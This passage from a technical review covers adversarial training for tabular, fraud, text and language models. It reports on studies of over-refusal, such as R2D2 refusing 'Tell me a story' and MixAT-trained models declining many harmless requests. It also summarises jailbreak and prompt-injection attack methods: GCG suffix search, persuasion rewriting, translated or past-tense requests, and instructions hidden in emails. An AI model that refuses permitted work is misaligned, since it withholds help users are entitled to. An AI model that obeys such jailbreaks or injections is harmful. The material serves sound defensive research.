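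*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) improves on CPGD with constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD). CPGD shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule, whereas CAPGD adapts them to its progress. CAPGD starts with a step of twice the distance limit. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving and the step size did not change at the last checkpoint. Each step keeps some of the direction of the previous one. The attack runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point nearby.

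CAPGD also repairs the record after every step by recalculating any feature that a rule defines as a formula of others. If a step lowers the loan to $9,500, the repair sets the instalment to $315.54, so the next gradient step starts from a record that satisfies the formula. Inequalities, like the one about open accounts, still depend on the penalties. Because the repair comes after the projection, it can push a record beyond the distance limit, so a final check has to cover distance as well as rules.

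In tests on 20 combinations of dataset and network, CAPGD fooled the network on 6,597 records where CPGD and another gradient attack, LowProFool, both failed. CPGD succeeded on only 132 records and LowProFool on 3, and CAPGD succeeded on all of those too. On the botnet data, however, CAPGD never fooled any of the five networks.

The records CAPGD produces on the loan data also need checking. In *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025) found that CAPGD reduced accuracy the most of four attacks, to 30.8%, but also broke the rules by far the most, with a total violation of 157.8 against 29.9 for plain PGD. Their own attack alternates PGD with a diffusion model that pulls the record back towards realistic data. It reduced accuracy to 39.8%, with a violation of 1.8. Their accuracies probably count invalid records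 as successful attacks, since plain PGD does well too. The violation total squares each error, so a few large errors may dominate it. Even so, anyone who trains or tests with CAPGD should discard the invalid records, as Simonetto and colleagues do.

### Genetic search and the combined attack

MOEVA needs no gradient. It starts with many copies of the original record, which already obeys the rules, and produces new candidates in generations. Each child takes some features from one parent and the rest from another. The search then makes random changes to the mutable features, within their permitted ranges. It scores every candidate on the model's probability for the correct class, the distance from the original and the total rule penalty, and lower is better for all three. It sorts the candidates into ranks, placing one lower if another is at least as good on all three scores and better on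 at least one. The top-ranked candidates survive and supply the parents of the next generation.

The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed. Simonetto and colleagues tested it on five neural networks for tabular data. Two of them, TabTransformer and TabNet, use attention, which weighs features against one another. TabTransformer uses it to build embeddings of the categories, and TabNet uses it to select features in several steps. RLN learns a separate regularisation strength for each weight, STG learns gates that switch features on or off, and VIME first learns to fill in hidden values. The table shows accuracy on records from the class that attackers want to escape, and the running time of each attack.

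| Undefended network and data | No attack (%) | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, phishing | 93.6 | 10.9%, 1 s | 18.2%, 75 s | 8.9%, 17 s |
| TabTransformer, loans | 69.5 | 27.1%, 5 s | 10.7%, 124 s | 7.9%, 83 s |
| TabNet, intensive care | 79.7 | 10.2%, 5 s | 13.9%, 77 s | 5.3%, 25 s |
| VIME, botnets | 95.1 | 95.1%, 4 s | 40.8%, 107 s | 40.8%, 116 s |

Neither CAPGD nor MOEVA is always the stronger attack, which is a good reason to combine them, as CAA does. CAPGD is typically a little over 20 times faster than MOEVA, and the ratio ranges from about 11 to 75 over all 20 combinations. The figure of 75 that Simonetto and colleagues give is therefore the best case. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) also uses CAA to test pretrained models.

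CAPGD is fast enough to use in training. With ten steps from each of two starting points, a training update takes about 43 units of computation, the same as with Cat-PGD. MOEVA makes 100 new candidates in each of 100 generations, so it needs 10,000 model calls per record. The loan data has about 183,000 training records in the attacked class, so one training pass with MOEVA would take about 1.8 billion calls. MOEVA and CAA are therefore better used only for testing.

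MOEVA can still supply examples for a one-off retraining. In the 2021 experiments, retraining the loan network on MOEVA's examples lowered MOEVA's success rate from 97.5% to 85.2%, while retraining on the same number of CPGD examples lowered it only to 94.9%. On the botnet data, retraining on MOEVA's examples lowered its success rate from 100% to 0.8%. These tests were demanding because the attacks had four times the distance limit used for retraining.

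Simonetto and colleagues also tried adding rules as a defence. They gave the network new features, each equal to 1 if exactly one of two existing features is above its average, and required attacks to keep these consistent. MOEVA's success rate fell to 80.4% on the loan data and to zero on the botnet data. But an attacker can compute such a feature from the other two instead of searching for its value, much as CAPGD computes the instalment. Some of this gain therefore probably comes from making the search harder rather than making the model more robust.

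### Carrying changes through to computed features

The instalment formula uses values from a single row, but many features in a fraud model also summarise other rows. For example, a feature might count a card's payments over the last 24 hours. To raise that count from 5 to 12, a fraudster would have to make seven more payments, and each payment would change other features too. An attack that edits the count directly may produce a record that no sequence of payments could create.

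Melo and colleagues, several of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, let the attacker change only the raw payment, then update the features computed from it. Some updates are exact. If a card's spending over the last hour is $1,200, including the current payment of $100, lowering that payment to $50 reduces the total to $1,150. Switching to a new card resets the payment count to 1.

Changing the time of a payment is harder, because it changes which payments fall within the 24 hours. Recomputing every feature would be too slow inside the training loop, so Melo and colleagues estimate them. One payment makes little difference to a busy feature, such as a large shop's monthly sales count, so they look up the average value at the new hour. For quieter features, they train a regression model to predict the new value from the original payment and the length of the delay. They drop the features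 that these models estimate badly, which doesn't noticeably hurt the undefended fraud model.

The costs come from interviews with fraud experts and are scaled so that making the largest change of every kind costs 100. A new network address costs 3, a new location 4, a change of time up to 18 and a change of amount up to 26. Replacing the card costs 33 if its other details stay the same and 49 if they change too.

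Melo and colleagues' fraud model is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, so the inner attack is a greedy search for the changes that lower the fraud score most. In each round of training, they attacked 5% of the fraudulent payments in the training data and added trees until the model's performance stopped improving. They used about 34 million online payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent.

Only 1.2% of the payments are fraudulent, so a model that approved everything would be 98.8% accurate. Melo and colleagues therefore report partial AUC, which measures how much fraud the model catches while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest payments. The undefended model scored 0.42. Adversarial training lowered the score on unaltered payments by 4 to 7%, to about 0.39 to 0.40 if the loss is relative. But it prevented a drop of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the undefended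 model did no better than guessing.

Budgets of 65 and 82 gave similar robustness because both let the attacker replace the card. Kireev and colleagues saw the same pattern with budgets in dollars. A model trained with a budget of 30, which is too small to replace the card, resisted small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets.

The attacks used for testing rely on the same estimates as those used for training, so an error in the estimates would affect both and go unnoticed. A bank could check for such errors by recomputing the features exactly for a few thousand attacked payments. Each attack also alters only one payment, whereas a fraudster may plan a series.

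### The TabularBench results

TabularBench is the largest test of adversarial training on mixed-type data. It covers five datasets, the five networks described above and six ways of generating extra training data.

| Data | Rows | Features | Linking rules | Share in the attacked class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (CTU) | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | 0.7% |
| Loans (LCLD) | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | 20% |
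| Malware | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | 54.5% |
| Phishing addresses (URL) | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | 50% |
| Intensive care (WiDS) | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | 8.6% |

Simonetto and colleagues trained each network with and without adversarial training, and with and without each kind of extra data. They report 270 models on the four datasets other than malware. They trained the basic adversarially trained models against plain PGD, which ignores the rules that link columns, and tested them against CAA. Any gains therefore extend beyond resistance to the attack used in training.

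The table gives robust accuracy under CAA, first with ordinary and then with adversarial training, without extra data.

| Network | Botnets | Loans | Malware | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 → 95.3 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 94.0 → 95.0 | 8.9 → 56.7 | 45.9 → 65.1 |
| RLN | 94.1 → 97.1 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 94.0 → 96.0 | 10.8 → 56.2 | 60.9 → 66.6 |
| VIME | 40.8 → 94.0 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 95.0 → 92.0 | 49.5 → 69.8 | 50.3 → 52.1 |
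| STG | 95.3 → 95.1 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 93.0 → 93.0 | 58.0 → 90.0 | 63.8 → 45.2 |
| TabNet | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 97.0 → 99.0 | 11.0 → 91.8 | 5.3 → 58.4 |

(For STG on the intensive-care data, the benchmark's main table gives 50.3% before adversarial training, but its detailed results and the earlier CAA paper both give 63.8%.)

In Simonetto and colleagues' results, adversarial training raised robust accuracy in 18 of the 25 cases, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in five, although they write that it improved in all cases. Some gains were very large, such as TabTransformer's rise from 7.9% to 70.3% on the loan data. But STG's robust accuracy on the same data fell from 53.6% to 12.1%, and TabNet's clean accuracy on the botnet data fell from 96.0% to 0.2%.

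The malware networks were robust before any adversarial training. This may be due more to the distance limit than to the networks. Many of the malware features are yes-or-no flags, and flipping one changes the input by a distance of 1, which is over the limit of 0.5.

The test attack has to follow the rules that link columns, or the results can badly overstate a model's robustness. On the botnet data, undefended TabNet kept 96.1% accuracy under an attack that ignored the rules, because the altered records were invalid and counted as failed attacks. Its accuracy fell to 0.0% under CAA, which follows the rules.

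### High scores from models that flag everything

TabularBench measures clean and robust accuracy only on the attacked class. Clean accuracy is the share of botnets, bad loans or phishing addresses that the model catches, and false alarms don't affect it. A model that flags every record would therefore score 100% on both. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the overall accuracy, the share of the attacked class caught and the size of that class, all of which the benchmark reports.

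| Network and data | Robust accuracy (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VIME, botnets | 40.8 → 94.0 | 0 → 0 |
| RLN, loans | 0.0 → 63.0 | 37 → 39 |
| TabTransformer, loans | 7.9 → 70.3 | 38 → 45 |
| TabTransformer, phishing | 8.9 → 56.7 | 6 → 8 |
| STG, phishing | 58.0 → 90.0 | 9 → 22 |
| TabNet, phishing | 11.0 → 91.8 | 5 → 59 |
| TabNet, intensive care | 5.3 → 58.4 | 22 → 98 |
| STG, loans | 53.6 → 12.1 | 36 → 6 |

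A model that flags records at random has a robust accuracy equal to its false-alarm rate, so robust accuracy is meaningful only when it exceeds that rate. The gains for VIME, RLN and TabTransformer are real. RLN's result on loans is perhaps the best trade-off here, with robust accuracy rising by 63 points and false alarms by two. TabNet's gain in intensive care is misleading, because the model predicts death for nearly every patient and its overall accuracy is 10.4%.

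Counting false alarms also changes the explanation for STG's failure on loans. After adversarial training, STG flags far fewer loans, both good and bad. It catches 15.6% of the bad loans without an attack and 12.1% under attack, so most of the drop in detection comes from flagging fewer loans overall rather than from greater vulnerability.

With extra data, 17 models have a robust accuracy of 100%, but they all flag every record or nearly every record. Their Matthews correlations, which would be 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing, are all below 0.01. Simonetto and colleagues leave collapsed models out of their main figures, but these models rank at the top when the full results are sorted by robust accuracy.

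Some of the collapsed models may be recoverable with a new decision threshold. Adversarially trained TabNet catches 0.2% of botnets, but its AUC is 0.978, so it scores a random botnet connection above a random legitimate one 97.8% of the time. The model still separates the two classes, but its threshold for raising an alarm is in the wrong place. A practitioner could choose a new threshold on held-out data, then would have to attack the model again, because the published robust accuracy doesn't apply to the new threshold. Changing the threshold would not fix other models. RLN, trained adversarially with synthetic data from the CTGAN generator, has an AUC of 0.425 on the intensive-care data, which is worse than guessing.

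### Adding synthetic data

The best robust image models train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. TabularBench tries the same idea with five generative models, each producing 100 synthetic rows for every real one. It also tries Cutmix, which combines half the features of one row with half the features of another from the same class. Every training batch contains equal numbers of real and synthetic rows.

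Synthetic data improved two of the weak results on loans. Adding rows generated by TVAE, a variational autoencoder for tables, raised the robust accuracy of adversarially trained VIME from 10.4% to 66.1%, while false alarms rose from 35% to 39%. STG's robust accuracy rose from 12.1% to 67.8%, also with 39% false alarms. That is 14 points more robust accuracy than ordinary STG, with three points more false alarms.

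No data generator was best in every case. In 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and network, adding data from at least one generator raised robust accuracy under adversarial training, and Cutmix, the simplest generator, was the best choice in seven. But on phishing addresses, Cutmix lowered the robust accuracy of adversarially trained STG from 90.0% to 42.7%.

Simonetto and colleagues rate CTGAN best for clean performance, but their measure gives higher scores to models that flag more cases. With CTGAN, adversarially trained VIME reaches 76.8% robust accuracy on the loan data but wrongly flags 53% of good loans. CTGAN also raises the share of bad loans that adversarially trained TabTransformer catches on the same data from 73.9% to 79.5%, but lowers its AUC from 0.711 to 0.694.

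Synthetic data can also help without adversarial training. TabNet, trained ordinarily with added rows from GOGGLE, a generator that learns which features depend on one another, had 89.6% robust accuracy and 23% false alarms on phishing addresses. With adversarial training and no synthetic data, it had 91.8% robust accuracy but 59% false alarms. This is only one network on one dataset, but it makes ordinary training with synthetic data a sensible baseline.

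TabNet collapsed most often. Several of its collapses happened with ordinary training on synthetic data, so adversarial training isn't the only cause. Simonetto and colleagues looked for a defect in WGAN, a generator whose synthetic loan data had led to a collapse. They compared its rows with those of a generator that had caused no collapse, but found nothing that explained the difference, and a detector could not distinguish the two sets.

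### Larger attack budgets

All these figures depend on how long the attack searches. For the CAA paper, Simonetto and colleagues strengthened the attack on undefended botnet networks, which had seemed the most robust. Allowing a larger distance or more gradient steps made little difference. But doubling the genetic search from 100 to 200 generations brought RLN from 94% to below 40%, and 1,000 generations brought it to zero. VIME fell in the same way, while TabTransformer and STG held up. RLN's 94% was therefore high because the search had stopped too early, and the 94.0% for adversarially trained VIME on the same data also comes from a search of 100 generations.

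TabularBench tested attack budgets of up to 100 gradient steps, 1,000 generations and a distance of 5. On phishing addresses, the best models that combined adversarial training with extra data remained robust to the longer searches. For VIME, RLN and TabTransformer, this combination also remained more robust than adversarial training alone.

Distance had a larger effect. At a distance limit of 5, TabNet with adversarial training alone fell from 91.8% to 0%, while the best TabNet with extra data stayed above 40%. With features scaled from 0 to 1, a distance of 5 lets an attacker flip 25 yes-or-no features or switch 12 categories, and so change much of a 63-feature record. A phisher might be able to make that many changes to a web address, but a loan applicant could hardly make that many to a credit history.

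## Training on text: word substitutions and language models

A sentence is much like a row of categorical features, where each position holds one word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Adversarial training on text can either substitute real words, which is slow, or perturb the word embeddings, which is fast but produces inputs that don't correspond to any actual text. Researchers have compared these options far more often on text than on tabular data, using models from small film-review classifiers to language models with billions of weights.

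### What a distance between words means

Networks learn word embeddings from the sentences in which words appear, so words with similar uses, such as "film" and "movie", end up close together. A small change to a word's embedding therefore tends to move it towards words that a reader might accept in its place. Distance is only a rough guide to meaning, though, because "good" and "bad" also appear in similar sentences.

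Embeddings in a fraud model don't have this property, because training places two email domains close together if they are similar evidence of fraud, regardless of what it costs to switch between them. Gmail.com and earthlink.net could be close together even though the switch costs $50. An attack on a table's embeddings therefore needs a separate list of permitted changes and their costs, such as Cat-PGD's cost matrix.

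Attacks on words also work better with a list of allowed substitutes. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) lets the attacker replace each word with any of its synonyms, and compares several ways to represent these choices in the embedding space. Suppose a word lies at (0, 0) and its two synonyms at (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both synonyms are 2.24 away, so a ball around the word needs at least that radius to include them. That ball has an area of 15.7 and would also include an unrelated word at (−1.5, −1). The smallest box with sides parallel to the axes has an area of 4. The convex hull, which is the triangle connecting the three words, has an area of only 1.5. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions instead of two, and the wasted space in the box, outside the hull, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

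Dong and colleagues' method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), replaces a word with a blend of its synonyms' embeddings, which is a point in their convex hull. Cat-PGD later did the same with categories, but ASCC also discourages even blends. Its attack maximises the loss minus a penalty on the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_j w_j\log w_j$. The entropy is 0.69 for an even mix of two words, 0.20 for a 95–5 mix and zero for a single word.

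The table gives robust accuracy on IMDB film reviews for two kinds of network under two word-substitution attacks. One is a genetic attack, like the one in the PADVT tests. The other, PWWS, replaces the most influential words first.

| Training | LSTM: genetic, PWWS (%) | Convolutional: genetic, PWWS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0, 0.2 | 7.0, 11.3 |
| Ball around the embeddings | 20.1, 11.7 | 36.7, 46.2 |
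| Box around the synonyms | 64.7, 59.6 | 75.0, 69.5 |
| Real substitutions, chosen by gradient | 72.5, 66.7 | 51.2, 74.1 |
| ASCC | 79.0, 77.1 | 78.2, 76.2 |

Ball-based training does worst among the defences by a wide margin. Training on real substitutions does much better but unevenly, probably because a single gradient poorly predicts the effect of replacing a whole word. Its weakness is clearer in Xu and colleagues' tests of PADVT, where training on real substitutions (Hot-Flip) kept far less accuracy on IMDB under exhaustive search than ASCC did. In those tests, ball-based training lowered clean accuracy by 17 points, while ASCC and Hot-Flip each lowered it by about two.

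The entropy penalty accounts for much of ASCC's success. Without it, ASCC had 80.6% clean accuracy and 61.6% robust accuracy under PWWS. With a moderate penalty, the figures were 82.2% and 75.7%, so keeping the attack close to real words improved both. Cat-PGD has no such penalty, and adding one would be a way to narrow the gap between its blends and real records with little extra computation.

### Robust overfitting in pretrained text models

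Ball-based training remained popular for pretrained models such as BERT, partly because it often raises clean accuracy. Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, tested three of these methods (FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT) on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences. Clean accuracy rose from 92.0% to between 92.3% and 92.7%. But robust accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that substitutes similar words, was still only 6.3% to 14.6%, compared with 7.0% without these methods. The gain was larger for a newer model, DeBERTa, on news articles, where robust accuracy rose from 12.6% to between 25.6% and 27.5%.

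The FreeLB model classified roughly 80% of SST-2 sentences correctly under a ten-step PGD attack on the embeddings, but only 8.9% under TextFooler's word substitutions. Testing it only with the kind of attack used in training would have made it seem fairly robust. The small perturbations used in training probably act as a regulariser, which would explain the better clean accuracy, but don't often reach the embedding of another word.

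These models also overfit quickly. Their loss on attacked training sentences fell to almost zero within a few passes over the data, while their loss on attacked test sentences rose from the start. When Zhu and Rao attacked the training sentences again from new random starting points, the models still classified nearly all of them correctly, so they had memorised the training data. This differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which the inner attack stops working.

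Weight decay and moderate dropout did not stop the rise in test loss. Heavy dropout did, but it left robust accuracy low. Flooding, which replaces the training loss $J$ with $|J-b|+b$, kept the test loss under PGD low and stable. Once the loss falls below a chosen level $b$, the updates push it back up. With $b=0.1$, for example, a loss of 0.04 counts as 0.16. Under TextFooler, flooding raised the robust accuracy of FreeLB from 8.9% to 11.9% on SST-2 but lowered that of TAVAT from 14.6% to 11.2%. Fixing overfitting to embedding attacks therefore does little for robustness to real word substitutions. Flooding takes one line of code and may be worth trying on payment data, where Cat-PGD overfitted in a similar way. The test there would need to be a real-record attack.

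### What token search costs in a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Adversarial training against jailbreaks differs from the classifier case because it has a specific bad answer to avoid. The attacker changes a harmful request $x$ to make a harmful answer $\hat y$ as likely as possible, and training then minimises

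$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u).$$

The first term makes a refusal $y$ more likely, the second makes the harmful answer less likely, and the third trains the model on ordinary requests $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) finds the change by token search. It uses Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appends a suffix of meaningless tokens to the request. Each step computes one gradient, uses it to shortlist token swaps and runs the model on about 500 of them. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT), which replaces this search with ten gradient steps on the request's embeddings. A variant, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests.

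Five GCG steps take 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes, 128.5 times as many in total as the embedding attack, which takes 10 of each. Over a whole training run, R2D2 used 299 times as many passes as CAPO and about 700 times as many as CAT. The difference in money is much smaller. *MixAT* (2025) lists 128 GPU-hours and $192 for R2D2 on a seven-billion-parameter model, against 13 GPU-hours and $20 for CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues' timings of single updates, 1,567.8 seconds for R2D2 and 3.2 for CAT, would imply totals of 871 GPU-hours and 42 minutes. Real runs differ from both figures, partly because R2D2 stores its suffixes and improves them over time. The expected saving in practice is therefore about tenfold.

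The embedding attack moves each token's embedding by only 5 to 10% of the average embedding's length, and the result seldom corresponds to any real token. Xhonneux and colleagues nevertheless found that CAT made five small models (two to seven billion parameters) more robust to attacks with real text. The gain came from the attacks, since the same fine-tuning without them gave no robustness. A single large attack step worked about as well as ten, but reduced usefulness slightly more. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks could stand in for GCG. But their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation rests on just four models, all variants of one.

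### Starting from real text

*MixAT* combines the two kinds of attack. In half of the training batches, it first rewrites the harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as an appeal to authority, and then runs the embedding attack from the result. The other half starts from the plain request. The continuous search therefore often begins from real text that is already harmful.

The next table compares methods on the model Zephyr-7B. The attack columns give the percentage of 40 harmful requests that got a harmful answer. "Any attack" counts a request if at least one of seven kinds of test succeeded. The last column gives the percentage of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered.

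| Training | Cost ($) | GCG | Rewriting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.0 | 87.5 | 100 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 (token search) | 192 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT (embeddings) | 20 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Rewritten requests only | 9 | 55.0 | 2.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| MixAT | 11 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 80 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

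(The paper's text gives 12.5% for MixAT under any attack, a difference of one request.)

Training on one kind of real text protects mainly against that kind. R2D2 stops GCG completely but fails on two thirds of rewritten requests, while training on rewritten requests leaves a model vulnerable to GCG. CAT's protection is more even, but it still fails on two thirds of requests when the attacker can try every attack. MixAT fails much less often in that case. It also takes less time to train than CAT, but only because it trains for 300 steps instead of 760; each step takes about 50% longer. Adding GCG to a tenth of MixAT's training examples makes training nearly eight times as long and reduces the failures from six requests to three.

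How the attacks are combined also matters. DualAT, a variant that alternates between rewritten requests and embedding attacks on plain ones without combining them, failed on 22.5% of requests. Starting one attack from the result of another would transfer easily to fraud data. A bank could pick a random affordable switch of email domain or card, then run Cat-PGD from the changed record. This would search regions that a path from the original record may not reach. Neither *MixAT* nor Kireev and colleagues test this.

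The results of these tests also depend on how people run them. PAIR is an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. Xhonneux and colleagues report that it succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. *MixAT* reports the reverse ranking, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for a released CAT model. Both papers used 40 requests from the same benchmark, so the disagreement probably comes at least partly from differences in the attacking model or its settings.

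### Models that refuse too much

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, just as a fraud model that flags every payment has a robust accuracy of 100%. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 over-refused to some extent. It refused "Tell me a story" because the harmful requests in its training data were phrased as commands. When asked politely, it would both tell a story and explain how to build a bomb.

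Standard benchmarks can miss this problem. Many test knowledge with multiple-choice questions and don't use the chat format, in which the model does most of its refusing. R2D2 lost just 0.1 points on one such benchmark, MMLU, but answered only a third of the harmless requests in the table. MixAT also refuses more on stronger models. It answered 40% of the harmless requests on both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, and 47% on Qwen2.5-32B, while the undefended versions answered at least 98%. *MixAT* describes its trade-off between robustness and usefulness as the best available, but few companies would accept a chatbot that refuses more than half of such requests.

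### Training on short suffixes

Another way to save money is to keep the token search but make it shorter. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied how the length of the suffix in training affects robustness to longer ones. Their theory concerns a simplified transformer with one linear layer, which predicts a number from a list of worked examples. The attacker appends $M$ extra examples and can move each by a limited distance. After adversarial training, the bound on the model's error grows with

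$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}.$$

This ratio is 0.5 for a model trained on 10 altered examples and attacked with 25, and also for one trained on 20 and attacked with 100. Doubling the length used in training therefore keeps the ratio the same for attacks four times as long.

Fu and colleagues then trained five language models with GCG. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. Attack success also rose with the ratio in the formula, as the theory predicts. This is weaker evidence for the square root, since many other formulas that increase with test length and decrease with training length would also correlate with attack success.

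A table row has a fixed number of fields, so this result does not imply that training on one changed feature protects against five. The closest parallel would be a payment history to which a fraudster adds payments.

### Newer work on continuous training

Several papers from 2026 keep the embedding attack but study or change other parts of the training. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies why robustness to altered embeddings carries over to real tokens. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which changes how training averages the losses by weighting each attacked example in proportion to $e^{L/T}$, where $L$ is the example's loss and $T$ is a temperature that adapts during training. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3,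 the one with the higher loss gets 88% of the weight at $T=1$ and 55% at $T=10$.

WARDEN reduced the average attack success against CAPO from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral-7B and from 22.6% to 12.1% on Zephyr-7B. The gains were smaller where the original method was already strong. On Llama-3-8B, one version of WARDEN reduced attack success against CAT to zero, but the model answered only 65% of 40 simple harmless requests. The average covers direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG, and AutoDAN (a genetic search for jailbreaks). It probably understates how vulnerable these models are, because it leaves out PAIR and similar rewriting attacks, which succeeded most often against CAT in *MixAT*'s tests.

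Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, address that weakness. They note that adversarially trained models can still fail when someone translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. Such requests are ordinary text missing from the training set, and a search close to the training requests will not find them. They use a diffusion language model, which can generate a request to fit a given answer. For each harmful answer, they generate 1,000 requests, keep the 16 that work best against the model and run continuous training on those. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods, including MixAT with GCG. As in MixAT, the embedding attack works better when it starts from varied real text.

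### When continuous training failed

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from continuous training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page that a language model reads while doing a task for someone else. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on injected text containing ten extra embeddings, and the inner attack optimised these embeddings for five or ten steps. They compared this with training on injections from fixed text templates. The table shows how often six kinds of fixed injection succeeded, and the scores on a knowledge test (MMLU-Pro) and a mathematics test (GSM8K).

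| Training attack | Attack success (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.1 | 46.5 | 82.9 |
| Fixed text | 1.8 | 46.7 | 84.4 |
| Embeddings in random gaps, 5 steps | 7.0 | 45.3 | 82.6 |
| Embeddings in random gaps, 10 steps | 4.4 | 40.4 | 79.8 |
| Embeddings between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3 | 45.2 | 83.0 |
| Embeddings between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2 | 25.9 | 69.7 |
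| Embeddings at the end, 5 steps | 4.4 | 46.7 | 83.5 |
| Embeddings at the end, 10 steps | 2.2 | 38.9 | 80.4 |

All six continuous versions are less secure than the model trained on fixed text, and the more secure ones lose a lot of usefulness. But the attacks in this comparison are easy, because they are close to the templates that the fixed-text model trained on. When attacks adapted to that model, it failed 84.6 to 95.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues report no adaptive tests of the continuous versions, so the ranking could be different under adaptive attacks, which matter most.

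The comparison also differs from Xhonneux and colleagues' in its task, perturbation and training loss. They studied jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and the model should refuse, but in a prompt injection the user is honest and the model should do the original task as if the injection weren't there. CAT moves the embeddings of the whole request within a small ball, while the SecPO experiment adds ten new embeddings and leaves the text unchanged. Six configurations are also a small sample for a method that Xhonneux and colleagues describe as sensitive to its settings. The results are a good reason not to assume that continuous training works on a new task, but they don't contradict its success against jailbreaks.

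### Searching over text against prompt injection

Chen and colleagues had more success with real text. For each training example, one language model proposes injections, the model in training responds, and a third model scores the responses. The best of 240 attempts goes into the training batch, so 19,157 examples require about 4.6 million attempts. Training took 18 hours on 16 GPUs (288 GPU-hours), and there were also fees for the two commercial models. MixAT takes under two GPU-hours for a model of the same size on the same kind of GPU.

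They also changed the loss. The usual one, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to prefer a good response $y_w$ to a bad one $y_l$, relative to the preferences of the undefended model $\pi_0$. Let $h(x)$ be a model's log-odds in favour of the good response to an input $x$, so that $h(x)=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$. With $h_\theta$ for the model in training and $h_0$ for the undefended one, SecPO minimises

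$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})-h_0(x_{\text{clean}})\,]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a constant, and $x_{\text{inj}}$ and $x_{\text{clean}}$ are the same input with and without the injection. DPO differs only in using $h_0(x_{\text{inj}})$, and on that input the undefended model prefers the bad response. Suppose its log-odds in favour of the good response are −50 with the injection and +50 without it, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the model in training is now indifferent between the two. DPO treats this as a big improvement and gives the example a weight of 0.007 in the next update. SecPO compares the model with one that never saw the injection and gives the example a weight of 0.993.

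The table shows the success of three adaptive attacks that were not part of the training.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Genetic (%) | TAP (%) | PISmith (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text, DPO | 89.1 | 84.6 | 95.1 |
| Text search, DPO | 29.2 | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| Text search, SecPO | 12.3 | 12.2 | 7.0 |

The undefended model averaged 46.9% on six tests of usefulness, and the model averaged 47.5% after SecPO training, so this robustness came with no measurable loss of usefulness. The difference in tasks may explain much of the contrast with jailbreak training, where the model should refuse attacked inputs and can learn to refuse too often. In SecPO training, the right response to an attacked input is the one the undefended model would have given to the clean input, so the training also reinforces normal behaviour. Fraud detection is closer to the SecPO task, because the attack doesn't change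 the correct label.

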